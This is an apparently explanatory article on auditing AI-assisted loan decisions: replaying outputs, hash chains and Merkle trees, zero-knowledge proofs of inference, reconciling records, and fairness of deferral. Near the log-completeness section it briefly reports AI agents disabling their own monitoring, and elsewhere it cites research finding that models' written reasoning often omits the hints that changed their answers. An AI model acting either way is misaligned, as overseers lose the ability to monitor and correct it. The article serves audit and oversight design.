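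Longer outputs are harder to reproduce because one changed token affects everything after it. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026), grouping requests in batches of 32 changed 62 of 32,640 token choices (0.19%), all near-ties, while identical reruns changed none. But Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model, given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. A score that a model returns directly is therefore easier to replay than one it gives after several pages of reasoning.

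Operators can remove much of the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a deterministic mode gave one distinct output per test over 50 trials, while the normal mode gave up to 18. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that one such method makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower and that its results still differ between types of GPU. Changing the batch size is less dependable. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches on a single GPU, while *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found less variation with larger batches on two or four GPUs.

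Another option is a much smaller model. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) reports that a decision model with 624,000 parameters always gave the same action for the same input. Atkinson, whose company sells such systems, attributes this to a rule that always picks the highest-scoring action. That rule isn't enough by itself, since Cloudflare's models also pick the top answer. The model must also produce the same scores each time it receives the same input.

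### Checking a score that won't repeat exactly

If a decision can't be repeated exactly, the auditor can accept a rerun whose score falls within a tolerance of the stored score. To set the tolerance, the lender would first rerun a sample of cases on setups known to be correct and record how much the scores vary. A later difference of 0.0003 would then be ordinary noise, while a difference of 0.05 would need an explanation. When a score is within the tolerance of a threshold, a rerun can't settle which route was correct, so the auditor has to rely on the stored score.

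Karvonen and colleagues developed a version of this test for generated text. The provider and the checker share the seed of the random number generator, so the checker can reproduce the random part of each token choice. More than 98% of tokens then match. Where they differ, the checker measures how far the provider's token scored below the one the checker would have chosen. It averages this gap over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly.

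Small deviations are harder to detect when honest runs vary. With one model and two types of GPU, the checker had difficulty detecting that the provider had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The method also needs many tokens, so it can detect that a provider is running the wrong model but can't resolve a dispute about one applicant's score.

A zero-knowledge proof would settle that dispute, because it shows mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing the model. Generating these proofs is still too slow to be practical for language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes (2,646 seconds) to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model.

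### Replaying the model's recorded answers

An operator can avoid the problem by storing the model's responses and reusing them. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source system for AI agents that does this. ActiveGraph records every instruction, model response, tool result and rule change in one log, and rebuilds its state by working through the log from the start. It stores each model response under a hash of the whole request, so a replay that makes the same request gets the stored response without calling the model again.

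ActiveGraph has two replay modes. The permissive mode, the default when loading a run, reuses stored responses when a request matches and calls the model again when it doesn't, for example because someone has edited a prompt. The strict mode reruns the program, compares each event with the log and stops at the first difference. An auditor needs the strict mode because a permissive replay can mix old answers with new ones.

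The surrounding program must also behave predictably. It must not read the clock, generate its own random numbers or fetch outside data except through recorded channels. ActiveGraph doesn't check this in advance, so if a programmer breaks the rule, the first run works normally and the fault appears only in a strict replay.

A successful strict replay proves that the program does the same thing when it receives the same model responses. Nakajima calls this a proof that the run is reproducible, but it doesn't show that the model would give those responses again. It also doesn't show that the model ever gave them, because the replay would accept an invented response in the log. The published demonstration, with 671 events and 103 model calls, runs on prepared responses and needs no live model.

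The log also lets a user change a setting partway through a run and continue from there. If someone changes step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps come from the log and the rest run live. One such run shows one possible outcome. To attribute a difference in outcome to the new setting, the user should also rerun from step 150 several times with the old setting.

### When agents repeat the answer but not the work

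*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measures how often AI agents behave the same way when given the same case again. It uses 2,957 recorded runs on two invented tasks, triaging compliance alerts and handling errors in financial data, with 50 cases each. Local models ran each case eight times and hosted models three times. The figures below are the share of cases on which every run agreed.

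| Model and task | Final decision | Set of tools used | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 84% | 56% | 26% |

Using the same tools in a different order may be harmless, but using different tools can change what happens to a case. For a trade with a negative price, which was a data error, Sonnet 4 recorded "quarantine" in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a human in only one. In three compliance cases, GPT-OSS used the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions across runs.

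The rates for local and hosted models aren't directly comparable. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases, but eight runs will all agree in only 43%. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates matter less now than the method.

The records had a serious defect because they didn't distinguish real decisions from defaults. When the program couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's output, it stored the last label on the task's list, which was "investigate" for compliance and "quarantine" for data errors. A model that failed to answer eight times would have scored 100% for agreement. The three "quarantine" decisions on the negative price could also have been three failures to read the output. The lender's system should store unreadable output under its own reason code, such as OUTPUT_UNREADABLE, even if the case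 then goes to an officer like any other deferral.

Khatchadourian also found that the logs recorded a temperature of zero for the Anthropic models, although the program had never sent that setting. For cases in which decisions changed between runs, the program had also rewritten the logs with empty lists of tool outputs, so nobody could check whether the evidence had changed too.

Missing tool results can make a replay misleading. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replays decisions in an isolated copy of a company's systems and compares the original and replayed steps. In one test, a detector given only those steps classified all 40 tool timeouts as harmless, because its data didn't include the state of the tool. In a related experiment, adding the recorded replay conditions made it possible to identify 60 of 90 cases that needed further investigation, and adding the results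 of verification checks made it possible to identify all 90.

### Applying another rule to old cases

A lender considering a higher approval threshold can apply the new rule to last year's scores. In the earlier example with 1,000 past loans, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 moved 150 approvals to an officer. No model has to run, so the result is exact for those scores.

A past decision can be replayed under a new rule only if the record contains everything the rule needs. If the new rule also considers the applicant's existing debts, the record must show those debts as they stood on the day of the decision. The record must also contain the result of every check, including those after the first failure.

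Styra and Permit.io already sell tools that replay old access-permission requests against new policies (Solozobov, 2026, *DEMM-Bench*). An AI agent's decision is harder to replay this way because its effective policy includes the model version, the prompt, the available tools and the approval rules. *DEMM-Bench* tests whether a reviewer can tell if a record contains enough information to rederive the decision under a changed policy.

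It has 64 synthetic cases covering eight types of record, with different parts missing or contradictory. Only eight cases contain enough evidence. Simple checks for an execution trace or a valid data format each accepted 56 cases, 48 of them wrongly. A check for a signed or chained log entry accepted 40, 32 of them wrongly. All three checks accepted every record that lacked the policy, which a reviewer needs to replay a rule.

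Stricter checks accepted only the eight complete cases. Solozobov's own scorer did too, but it judged individual pieces of evidence correctly only 56% of the time. The correct answers come from the rules that Solozobov used to generate the cases, so the results don't show how often real records have these gaps. Solozobov reports how well each check judged the records, but doesn't report replaying any decisions under a changed policy.

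### A visible rule and an opaque score

The lender's routing rule may be fully open to inspection while the score remains unexplained. "Below 0.80, so an officer must review it" completely explains why application 48,213 went to review, but not why the model returned 0.72, which is what the applicant most needs to know. Vendors who describe a system as "inspectable" should say whether they mean the route, the score or both.

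A score is easiest to explain when the model is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the lender uses a scorecard that starts at 1.00, adds 0.90 for a steady income, subtracts 1.20 for two missed payments and adds 0.24 for 24 months with the same employer. The total is 0.94, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−total) converts to a score of 0.72. With the applicant's true figure of 108 months, the last item would be 0.89, raising the total to 1.59 and the score to 0.83. The applicant can see that an employer's letter would help, and the auditor can check the score without a GPU. But the scorecard doesn't show whether 1.20 is a fair penalty for two missed payments.

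For a more complex model, the lender might use feature attributions, which divide the score among the inputs. These can mislead even when calculated correctly. Suppose the model returns 0.83 unless an applicant has both missed payments and a short time in the job, in which case it returns 0.72. Shapley values, a standard method that averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, assign half of the 0.11 drop to each input. Correcting the employment record would raise the score to 0.83, but the attributions would lead the applicant to expect only 0.775, which is still too low for approval.

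An operator can also manipulate attributions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier for credit data that discriminated by gender, but two popular attribution methods attributed its decisions to a harmless feature. Those methods test a model on artificial variations of a case, and the classifier detected these variations and classified them without using gender.

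A controlled rerun gives the applicant a more direct answer. The auditor changes the default value of 24 months to 108, leaves everything else alone and runs the stored model again. If the score rises to 0.83, a change far larger than the model's normal variation between runs, the default value kept the application from automatic approval. This method requires access to the model, and it tests only the changes the auditor thinks to try.

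Language models can also write out their reasoning, which is easier to read than a list of attributions but may leave out what determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, so an operator would have to repeat the test on its own model.

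Fluent reasoning is poor evidence of a good decision. In Atkinson's study of advice for 800 students, a language model acting as judge favoured well-written recommendations to intervene, even when the reference rule called for no action. Atkinson wrote that rule, but a preference for good prose is a problem for any reviewer who relies on written explanations.

Written reasoning is more useful as a set of claims to check. Khatchadourian notes that to check a claim that an account exceeded its limit, a reviewer needs the account's value, the limit, the units and the date. Bhadane and colleagues would store such text as an assertion, separately from the facts. In their example, an agent reduces three exceptions to an insurer's guidelines to "one material issue". A reviewer can catch this only if the three original entries are still in the log. The reviewer should also compare the reasoning with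 the stored verdict, because the two can conflict, as they did in the Labor Day example.

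## How can an outsider tell that the record is complete and unaltered?

Every kind of replay relies on stored records. If someone at the lender changed application 48,213 from "defer" at 0.72 to "refuse" at 0.32, a replay of the rule would confirm the false version. Before relying on the records, a reviewer has to know that they are original and that none are missing.

| Failure | Example at the lender | What can expose it |
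|---|---|---|
| Altered entry | Someone rewrites 48,213 after the applicant complains | Linked hashes, if an outsider holds a copy of the latest one |
| Deleted entry | Someone removes 48,213 | The same, plus sequence numbers and a published count |
| Entry never written | The lender pays out a loan and records nothing | Comparison with the bank's list of payments |
| Entry false from the start | The model returns 0.83 and the program stores 0.72 | A rerun or a cryptographic proof for the score; original documents for the inputs |

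### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each record carries a link, which is the hash of the record's contents together with the previous record's link. The links below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Original contents | Original link | Link after a forger rewrites 48,213 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,212 | 0.91, approve | 5e1a | 5e1a |
| 48,213 | 0.72, defer | 9c07 | 41d8 |
| 48,214 | 0.31, refuse | b3f2 | 0e65 |

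The lender's program computed the link 9c07 by hashing record 48,213 together with the previous link, 5e1a. If a forger changes the record to a refusal at 0.32, the same calculation gives 41d8, which doesn't match the stored link. The forger can overwrite 9c07 with 41d8, but the program used 9c07 to compute the link of record 48,214, so the forger must recompute that link too, which gives 0e65. Every link then matches, and nobody who sees only the lender's files can tell that anything changed.

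A computer can rebuild a chain of a million records in seconds, so a chain that only the operator holds protects against accidents and careless tampering, but not against the operator. An outsider who had kept a copy of b3f2 would notice the change immediately.

Deleting record 48,213 breaks the chain in the same way and leaves a gap in the numbers, though the forger can renumber the later records while rebuilding the links. Deleting the newest record, 48,214, is even easier because the remaining chain is still valid and the numbers have no gap. The reviewer therefore needs a separate source for how many records there should be.

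Digital signatures don't prove to an outsider that a record is complete and unaltered if the operator holds the signing key. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a system for recording the actions of AI agents, in which a recorder signs and chains every event. They replaced, reordered and deleted events in thousands of trials, and their checker rejected every altered history. But these simulated attackers didn't have the recorder's key. Rhodes and Kang say the results confirm the mechanism but not its security, and their security theorem assumes that the key is safe. They also describe a recorder that replaces an event afterwards and generates a fresh seal, as a lender under investigation could do.

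An older design by Schneier and Kelsey (1999) changes the key after every entry and erases the old one. As Solozobov explains, this protects entries made before a break-in from undetected changes, but the intruder can still delete entries or add false ones afterwards. The design also defends only against intruders, not against the lender, which could keep the first key.

### Merkle trees and outside copies

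An applicant checking record 48,213 against the latest link of a chain would need every later record, including other people's applications. A Merkle tree avoids this. The lender hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, is left.

Suppose the tree holds records 48,212 to 48,215, and the applicant's record is 48,213. The lender gives the applicant the hash of 48,212 and the combined hash of 48,214 and 48,215. The applicant hashes their own record, combines the result with the first hash, combines that with the second, and compares the answer with the root. A tree of 1,000 records requires ten such hashes, and a tree of a million requires 20. None of them reveals another applicant's data if the lender adds a secret random value to each record before hashing it.

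The root is useful only if someone other than the lender has a copy. The lender could send it every evening, with the number of records, to the regulator or a public timestamping service. If an auditor later rebuilds the tree from the lender's files and gets a different root, the files have changed. Rhodes and Kang name Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website security certificates, as one model for their design.

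Even with an outside copy of each night's root, the lender can rewrite a record during the day, before that night's root is computed. An outsider can use the root to detect that a record has been deleted, but not to restore it. The lender could also send different roots to the regulator and the applicants, so everyone should be able to see the same published value. Giving each applicant a receipt on submission, with the application number and a hash of the application, would make daytime rewriting harder to hide and leave the applicant with evidence the lender can't delete.

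### Committing to a rule before using it

A hash can also prove that a rule existed before the decisions made under it. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed this for automated decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They wanted operators to be able to show that they applied one announced procedure to everyone, even if its contents stay secret. They called this property procedural regularity.

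Before 1 March, the lender would put version 14 of its rule in a file, with the thresholds of 0.80 and 0.40, the order of the checks and the executable code. It would add a long random number to the file, so that outsiders couldn't find the thresholds by trying every possible pair, then hash the file and publish the digest.

Later, the lender gives an auditor the file and the random number. The auditor hashes the file, compares the result with the published digest, and recomputes the route of each case. If the lender had changed 0.80 to 0.85 in April without publishing a new version, the recomputed routes would differ from the recorded ones for applicants who scored between the two values.

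A lender that wants to keep its thresholds from the applicant as well can use a zero-knowledge proof. The proof would show that the result is "defer" when the file behind the published digest is applied to the score behind this record's digest, without revealing the file or the score. Comparing a score with two thresholds takes very little computation, so the proof should also take little.

The lender could cheat by publishing digests of two different rules and later revealing whichever is more convenient. It should therefore publish exactly one digest for each policy version, with the version's number and start date. The commitment still doesn't show whether 0.80 was a reasonable threshold.

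### Proving that the model produced the score

A proof about the threshold is not much use if the stored score is false. The lender can also publish a digest of the model's weights and prove that this model computed 0.72 from the stored application. The same kind of proof could help guard against someone deliberately lowering a model's confidence.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main steps. The prover writes the computation as equations over whole numbers and commits to the intermediate values. To check a long sum, such as an entry in a matrix product, the prover and checker use sumcheck, which reduces a claim about 2^n terms to n short rounds. The checker sends a random number in each round, and a prover with a wrong total will almost certainly fail to give consistent answers. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows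 that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

This takes a lot of computation because there are so many intermediate values. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion committed values when a 32-billion-parameter model processes 16,384 tokens. Even so, provers have become much faster than the one that needed 44 minutes for a single token. The table includes the system for small models that Qu, Sun and colleagues built in *zkGPT*, and FlashProve, which Anthropic describes in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so their speeds are only roughly comparable.

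| System | Largest model in the reported results | Tokens processed per second | Hides the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 1.5, on a CPU | yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 | no |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | yes |

Generating a proof still takes far longer than running the model. Solberg reports that Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a production system needs to process the prompt. But proving a 4,096-token request with Sable cost 6.4 cents. At that price, a lender with 1,000 applications a month would pay $64 and store about 140 gigabytes of proofs each month. The proofs should cost far less if the lender's model is a scorecard with a handful of inputs.

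Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. The lender would produce that many in 19 months, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public, while FlashProve keeps the weights hidden.

Both systems generate proofs for an integer version of the model, because a proof needs exact arithmetic and ordinary servers round differently from run to run. The operator has to serve customers that same version, or the proof will cover a different model from the one they use. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Sable's integer version chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A lender would therefore need to reset and retest its thresholds on the integer version.

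By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that the model ranks highest. This would be enough to prove that a model's top answer was "yes". The lender's routing rule also uses the score for "yes", which was 0.72, so the proof would have to cover that number too.

Faster methods check only a sample of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider puts all intermediate values in a Merkle tree and reveals a few of them for checking. Building the tree took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports sampled proofs for models of up to 70 billion parameters, with a single run at the largest size. The provider must commit to the values before anyone chooses the sample, because otherwise it could compute the sampled parts honestly and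 cheat on the rest.

Sampling is good at detecting a provider that runs a cheaper model. If half of the computation is wrong, 20 random checks will almost certainly find an error. If one part in 1,000 is wrong, the same 20 checks will find an error only 2% of the time. But a lender that wanted to turn one applicant's 0.83 into 0.72 could run the whole model correctly and change only the last step. Song explicitly says that FlashProve-Next does not protect against small changes made to the output after the provider has done the full computation. For a dispute about one applicant, the lender therefore needs a full proof.

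Even a full proof starts from the stored application, so it would confirm the 0.72 despite the wrong employment figure.

### Making it impossible to act without a record

Hashes and proofs can't show that a record is missing if the system never wrote it. One remedy is to build the system so that it can't act until it has written a record.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer between AI agents and the tools they use. When an agent proposes a payment, the layer decides whether to permit, defer or deny it, and adds the decision to a hash chain. If it permits the payment, it issues a signed authorisation for that exact payment. The payment program rejects any request without a valid authorisation, so each payment it makes should have an earlier record. In Fatmi's test on one computer, none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded.

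Fatmi also measures what he calls coverage, a different quantity from the share of cases decided without deferral:

1 − (executions observed without a valid authorisation / all execution attempts)

The result was 0.9993 when nobody deliberately tried to bypass the control layer. Fatmi attributes the remaining 7 in 10,000 to faults and malformed requests that the test itself introduced. The larger problem is that the measure includes only attempts the test program can detect. If the lender makes 600 payments through the controlled program and an employee makes six more on the bank's website, measured coverage would be 100%, even though about 1% of the payments have no authorisation.

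Rhodes and Kang state the conditions for a complete record more precisely. Translated to the lender, they are:

- only the payment program's credentials can move money;
- the payment program must send the record to the recorder, and receive a signed acknowledgement, before it pays;
- no other credentials, including those of staff, can make a payment;
- nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

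If all four conditions hold, every payment has a record written before it. The proof is short, because the first and third conditions force every payment through one program and the second makes that program write the record first. A proof can't establish that the conditions hold, because that depends on passwords and bank permissions.

The security theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that an attacker can produce a false history that passes every check. That limit is the sum of the chances of broken cryptography, an unrecorded action, an undeclared input and a faulty clock. If there is a 2% chance that someone has leaked the payment credentials, the theorem can't put the risk below 2%, however strong the hash function is. An auditor should therefore spend more time checking who can make payments than checking the choice of hash function.

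Both designs cover actions but are much weaker on inaction. If the lender's program loses an application before it reaches the control layer, no money moves, so no authorisation is missing, and the applicant never gets a reply. A lender could discard unwanted applications this way and still satisfy all four conditions.

A separate system that the AI agents can't change should write the log, because agents have reportedly weakened the systems that monitor them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

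### Matching the log against outside records

The practical test of completeness is reconciliation, or comparing the log with records that somebody else keeps, such as payment records. To find missing entries, the auditor has to start with the payments and look for each one in the log. Checking log entries against the payments can reveal false entries but not missing ones.

| Outside source | What to look for in the log | What a missing record may mean |
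|---|---|---|
| The bank's list of loan payments | An approval for each payment | Someone lent money outside the recorded channel |
| The mailing company's list of letters | A refusal or a request for documents for each letter | Someone decided a case without recording it |
| The credit bureau's list of enquiries | An application for each enquiry | The system dropped an application after checking the applicant's credit |
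| Receipts held by applicants | The same number and contents | Someone deleted or replaced the application |

The auditor should match individual cases, because errors can cancel out in the totals. Suppose the bank lists 730 loan payouts in a month and the log contains 730 approvals. Matching them by application number might leave four payouts without an approval and four approvals without a payout. The unpaid approvals may be applicants who changed their minds. The unmatched payouts are loans that the recorded system never approved, and the lender has to explain them.

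If there are too many payments to match them all, the auditor can draw a random sample. If all 299 payments in a sample have a record, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of payments lack one. The calculation is the same as for the upper limit on an error rate when a sample contains no errors. The result covers only payments, so refused and deferred applications need their own sample, drawn from the credit bureau's enquiries or another list of people who applied.

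The outside source must be independent of the lender. If the lender runs both the log and the website that counts applications, one employee with access to both can delete an application from each, and the two will still agree. The bank and the credit bureau are better sources because they keep their lists for their own bookkeeping and the lender can't edit them. An application that the lender drops before any credit check appears on neither list, so the applicant's receipt may be the only evidence that it existed.

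## Can "undetermined" be used to disadvantage people unnoticed?

A reviewer who counts only refusals can miss discrimination, even with a complete and unaltered log. Deferred applicants face delays and extra paperwork, and some give up. They end up without a loan but aren't counted as refusals.

In the invented figures below, the lender receives 1,000 applications from people with long credit histories and 1,000 from people who recently moved to the country.

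| | Long credit history | Recent arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| System approved | 650 | 400 |
| System refused | 150 | 150 |
| System deferred | 200 | 450 |
| Officer approved after deferral | 130 | 225 |
| Officer refused after deferral | 50 | 90 |
| Applicant gave up after deferral | 20 | 135 |
| No loan in the end | 220 | 375 |

The system refuses the same share of both groups, and officers approve just over 70% of the files they finish for each group. But 37.5% of recent arrivals end up without a loan, compared with 22% of the others. Most of that difference, 11.5 of the 15.5 percentage points, comes from people who gave up, and those people don't appear in the lender's refusal statistics.

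### Why deferral falls unevenly

An "undetermined" category can disadvantage people without anyone intending it. If 72% of applicants repay overall, a sensible score for a nearly empty file is about 0.72, because the file contains little evidence to move the score away from the average. A file with ten years of regular payments might justify 0.93. The scores for thin files can be perfectly calibrated and still send every one of these applicants to the loan officer.

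*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. A lender may find one threshold at which two groups have equal coverage, but their coverage can differ again when the lender changes the threshold.

Deferral can also widen differences in accuracy between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, raised the confidence threshold on five image and text data sets and measured accuracy by group. Average accuracy rose on all five. In a task that involved judging pairs of sentences, having the model answer half as many cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. In a task that involved recognising hair colour in photographs,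 the worst group's accuracy fell, because the model assigned especially high confidence to its wrong answers about that group.

Jones and colleagues also compared each system with a reference that made the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but spread them without regard to group. The real systems did worse than this reference for the worst group. Training the models to be similarly accurate for every group largely solved the problem, but it required group labels in the training data. They left the fairness of unequal coverage itself to future work.

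The way a system calculates confidence also affects the gap in coverage between groups. Sahoo and colleagues changed an image classifier's confidence score without changing its answers. On pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds, this reduced the gap between overall coverage and coverage of the least-covered group from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6. The error rate rose by 1.5–2.3 points. On a second data set, the same change reduced the gap by at most 4.3 points and raised the worst group's error rate by 5.4–6.6 points. A lender therefore has to test such a change on its own applicants.

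An uneven queue can also make human reviewers less accurate. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which a collapsed lung was rare. With a target of deferring 10% of all cases, the methods deferred 38–48% of the collapsed lungs. In a separate experiment, 226 people classified galaxy images that a system had deferred. Those whose queue consisted mostly of one type were less accurate on that type, possibly because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers. Both experiments grouped cases by outcome rather than by kind of person, but a loan officer whose queue contains mostly good applicants could plausibly judge those applicants less accurately too.

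A difference in deferral rates doesn't prove unfairness. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines a system that predicts students' answers to maths questions. Its deferral rate was 19–22% for every gender category, but 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the age difference to harder questions and doesn't consider it unfair. The lender could give a similar explanation for recent arrivals, whose files are harder to judge, but it could still reduce the difference by accepting credit records from abroad.

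Deferral can also reduce bias if the developer plans for the person who receives the case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) trained models to account for the human decision-maker's biases, and in their experiments the whole system became more accurate and less biased.

### Withholding the prediction or showing it with a warning

When the model is uncertain, the lender can hide its prediction from the officer or show it with a warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) calls the first design selective abstention and the second selective friction, and compares them under UK law using hypothetical cases in consumer credit and criminal sentencing. In the paper's version of friction, a yellow flag marks the uncertain prediction.

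They object to withholding mainly because it creates two kinds of decision process. Some applicants get a quick decision with the model's help, while others wait for an officer who has no such help and may judge differently from other officers. If uncertainty is concentrated in groups with little data, those groups will more often get the slower and less consistent process.

Under the Equality Act, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold is such a rule. The lender would have to show why it couldn't use a less harmful alternative, such as recalibrating the model, setting thresholds by group or showing the prediction with a warning. They conclude that the warning is legally preferable because the officer keeps the information and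 every applicant goes through the same process.

The legal reasoning is careful, but it relies on longer waits and heavier reviews that the paper takes from other work and doesn't measure itself. Sargeant and colleagues admit that a warning could backfire if an officer refuses a loan because a favourable prediction was flagged. They cite research in which most human overrides were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. It is therefore still unclear whether warnings improve decisions.

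There is some evidence that withholding an answer does harm. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model.

Separate thresholds for each group can work well technically. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studied image classifiers that return a set of possible labels, which should contain the right one 90% of the time. With one shared threshold, the sets contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of those showing waterbirds on land. Group-specific thresholds raised the worst group's figure to about 85% without retraining the model. A lender would have more difficulty using this method, because a threshold that depends on an applicant's race or sex could itself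 be direct discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues note that the Act allows almost no justification for direct discrimination.

### Detecting deliberately lowered confidence

A lender could also use deferral to discriminate on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that labels unwanted applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a demanding review until they give up. Regulators then see few outright refusals.

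An operator can provably change a neural network's confidence for a chosen range of inputs without affecting its other outputs. In one credit test, the targets were the 2.16% of people in the data who were under 35, had credit scores below 600 and wanted a home-improvement loan. The model's overall accuracy was 91.71% before the change and 91.78% after it, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would not detect the manipulation.

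The manipulation does leave a trace in the calibration, because the model is now right much more often than its confidence implies. Rabanser and colleagues detect this in four steps:

1. The auditor collects reference cases with known outcomes, preferably ones that the lender has never seen.
2. The lender commits to its model, runs it on these cases and gives a zero-knowledge proof that this model produced the scores. Otherwise it could simply report better ones.
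3. The protocol calculates the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, as for the ECE, but doesn't average the gaps.
4. The auditor learns whether the gap in every bin is below a published tolerance, and learns nothing else about the model.

The table shows what happened to calibration in four of their tests, and how long the proof took for each reference case.

| Task | Share of cases targeted | Overall ECE before and after | Gap in the targeted bin | Proof time per case |
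|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 2.16% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 seconds |
| Income above $50,000 | 8.39% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 seconds |
| Age from a photograph | 22.92% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 seconds |
| Type of object in an image | 1.00% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 | under 333 seconds |

The bin-by-bin check matters most in the loan test. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an overall ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, because real models are never perfectly calibrated. The manipulated loan model has an overall ECE of 0.0292, so it would pass at a tolerance of 0.03, but its gap of 0.114 in the targeted bin is much harder to excuse as ordinary miscalibration.

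At the speeds measured on a laptop, proving all 9,000 reference cases for the loan model would take about an hour and 25 gigabytes of communication. Based on the paper's estimate for each case, proving the 4,741 photographs would take about 18 days and 6 terabytes. Newer proof systems are faster.

Failing the test doesn't prove bad intent, since models are often badly calibrated by accident. Milder manipulation is harder to detect. In the mildest loan test, the gap in the targeted bin was only 0.042, although the operator would also have found it harder to separate the targeted people from everyone else. The proof covers only the reference cases, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the lender uses the same model on real applicants.

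A calibration test also can't detect discrimination outside the model. The lender could leave the scores unchanged and add a rule that sends certain postcodes to review, or let some files wait longer in the queue.

### How a small group disappears in an average

Suppose the auditor has 10,000 reference cases. For 200 of them, or 2%, the model is right 95% of the time but has an average confidence of only 0.60. The gap for this group is 0.35, but it adds only 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007 to the overall ECE. An ECE that started at 0.015 would rise to 0.022, and the model would still pass with a tolerance of 0.03.

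Checking each bin helps, but other cases can dilute the gap there too. If 600 well-calibrated cases from other groups also have a confidence of about 0.60, the gap in their shared bin is (200 × 0.35)/800, or 0.0875. If the model is instead overconfident by 0.05 on those 600 cases, the errors partly cancel and the gap falls to 0.05. The auditor sees the full 0.35 only by calculating the group's results separately.

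The reference data must also include enough members of the group. If they included only 20 members instead of 200, alongside the same 600 well-calibrated cases, the gap in the bin would be 0.011, which looks like ordinary noise. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted cases from their reference data, detection became steadily less reliable. If the auditor calculates results by group, 50 cases are plenty to reveal a gap of 0.35, but reliably detecting a gap of 0.05 would take about 150.

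In the published tests, overall ECE rose by more than this arithmetic would give. The image test targeted 1% of cases, which could have raised ECE by at most 0.02, but ECE rose by 0.116, probably because other cases' scores changed too. Rabanser and colleagues note that confidence also tends to fall for cases similar to the targeted ones. This makes detection easier, but an auditor can't count on it happening.

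Averages also hide problems when nobody intends to deceive. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examines predictions of how Alzheimer's disease will progress, given as ranges that should contain the true value at a stated rate. The ranges met that rate overall but fell short for the high-risk subgroup in 57 of 68 checks. They also met it on average across demographic groups, but only because groups with good results offset shortfalls of about 5 percentage points for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points for people with little education.

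Broad groups can hide differences in the same way. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) points out that a system can perform equally well for men and women but still have large differences in performance between occupations within each sex.

### What to compute from the audit trail

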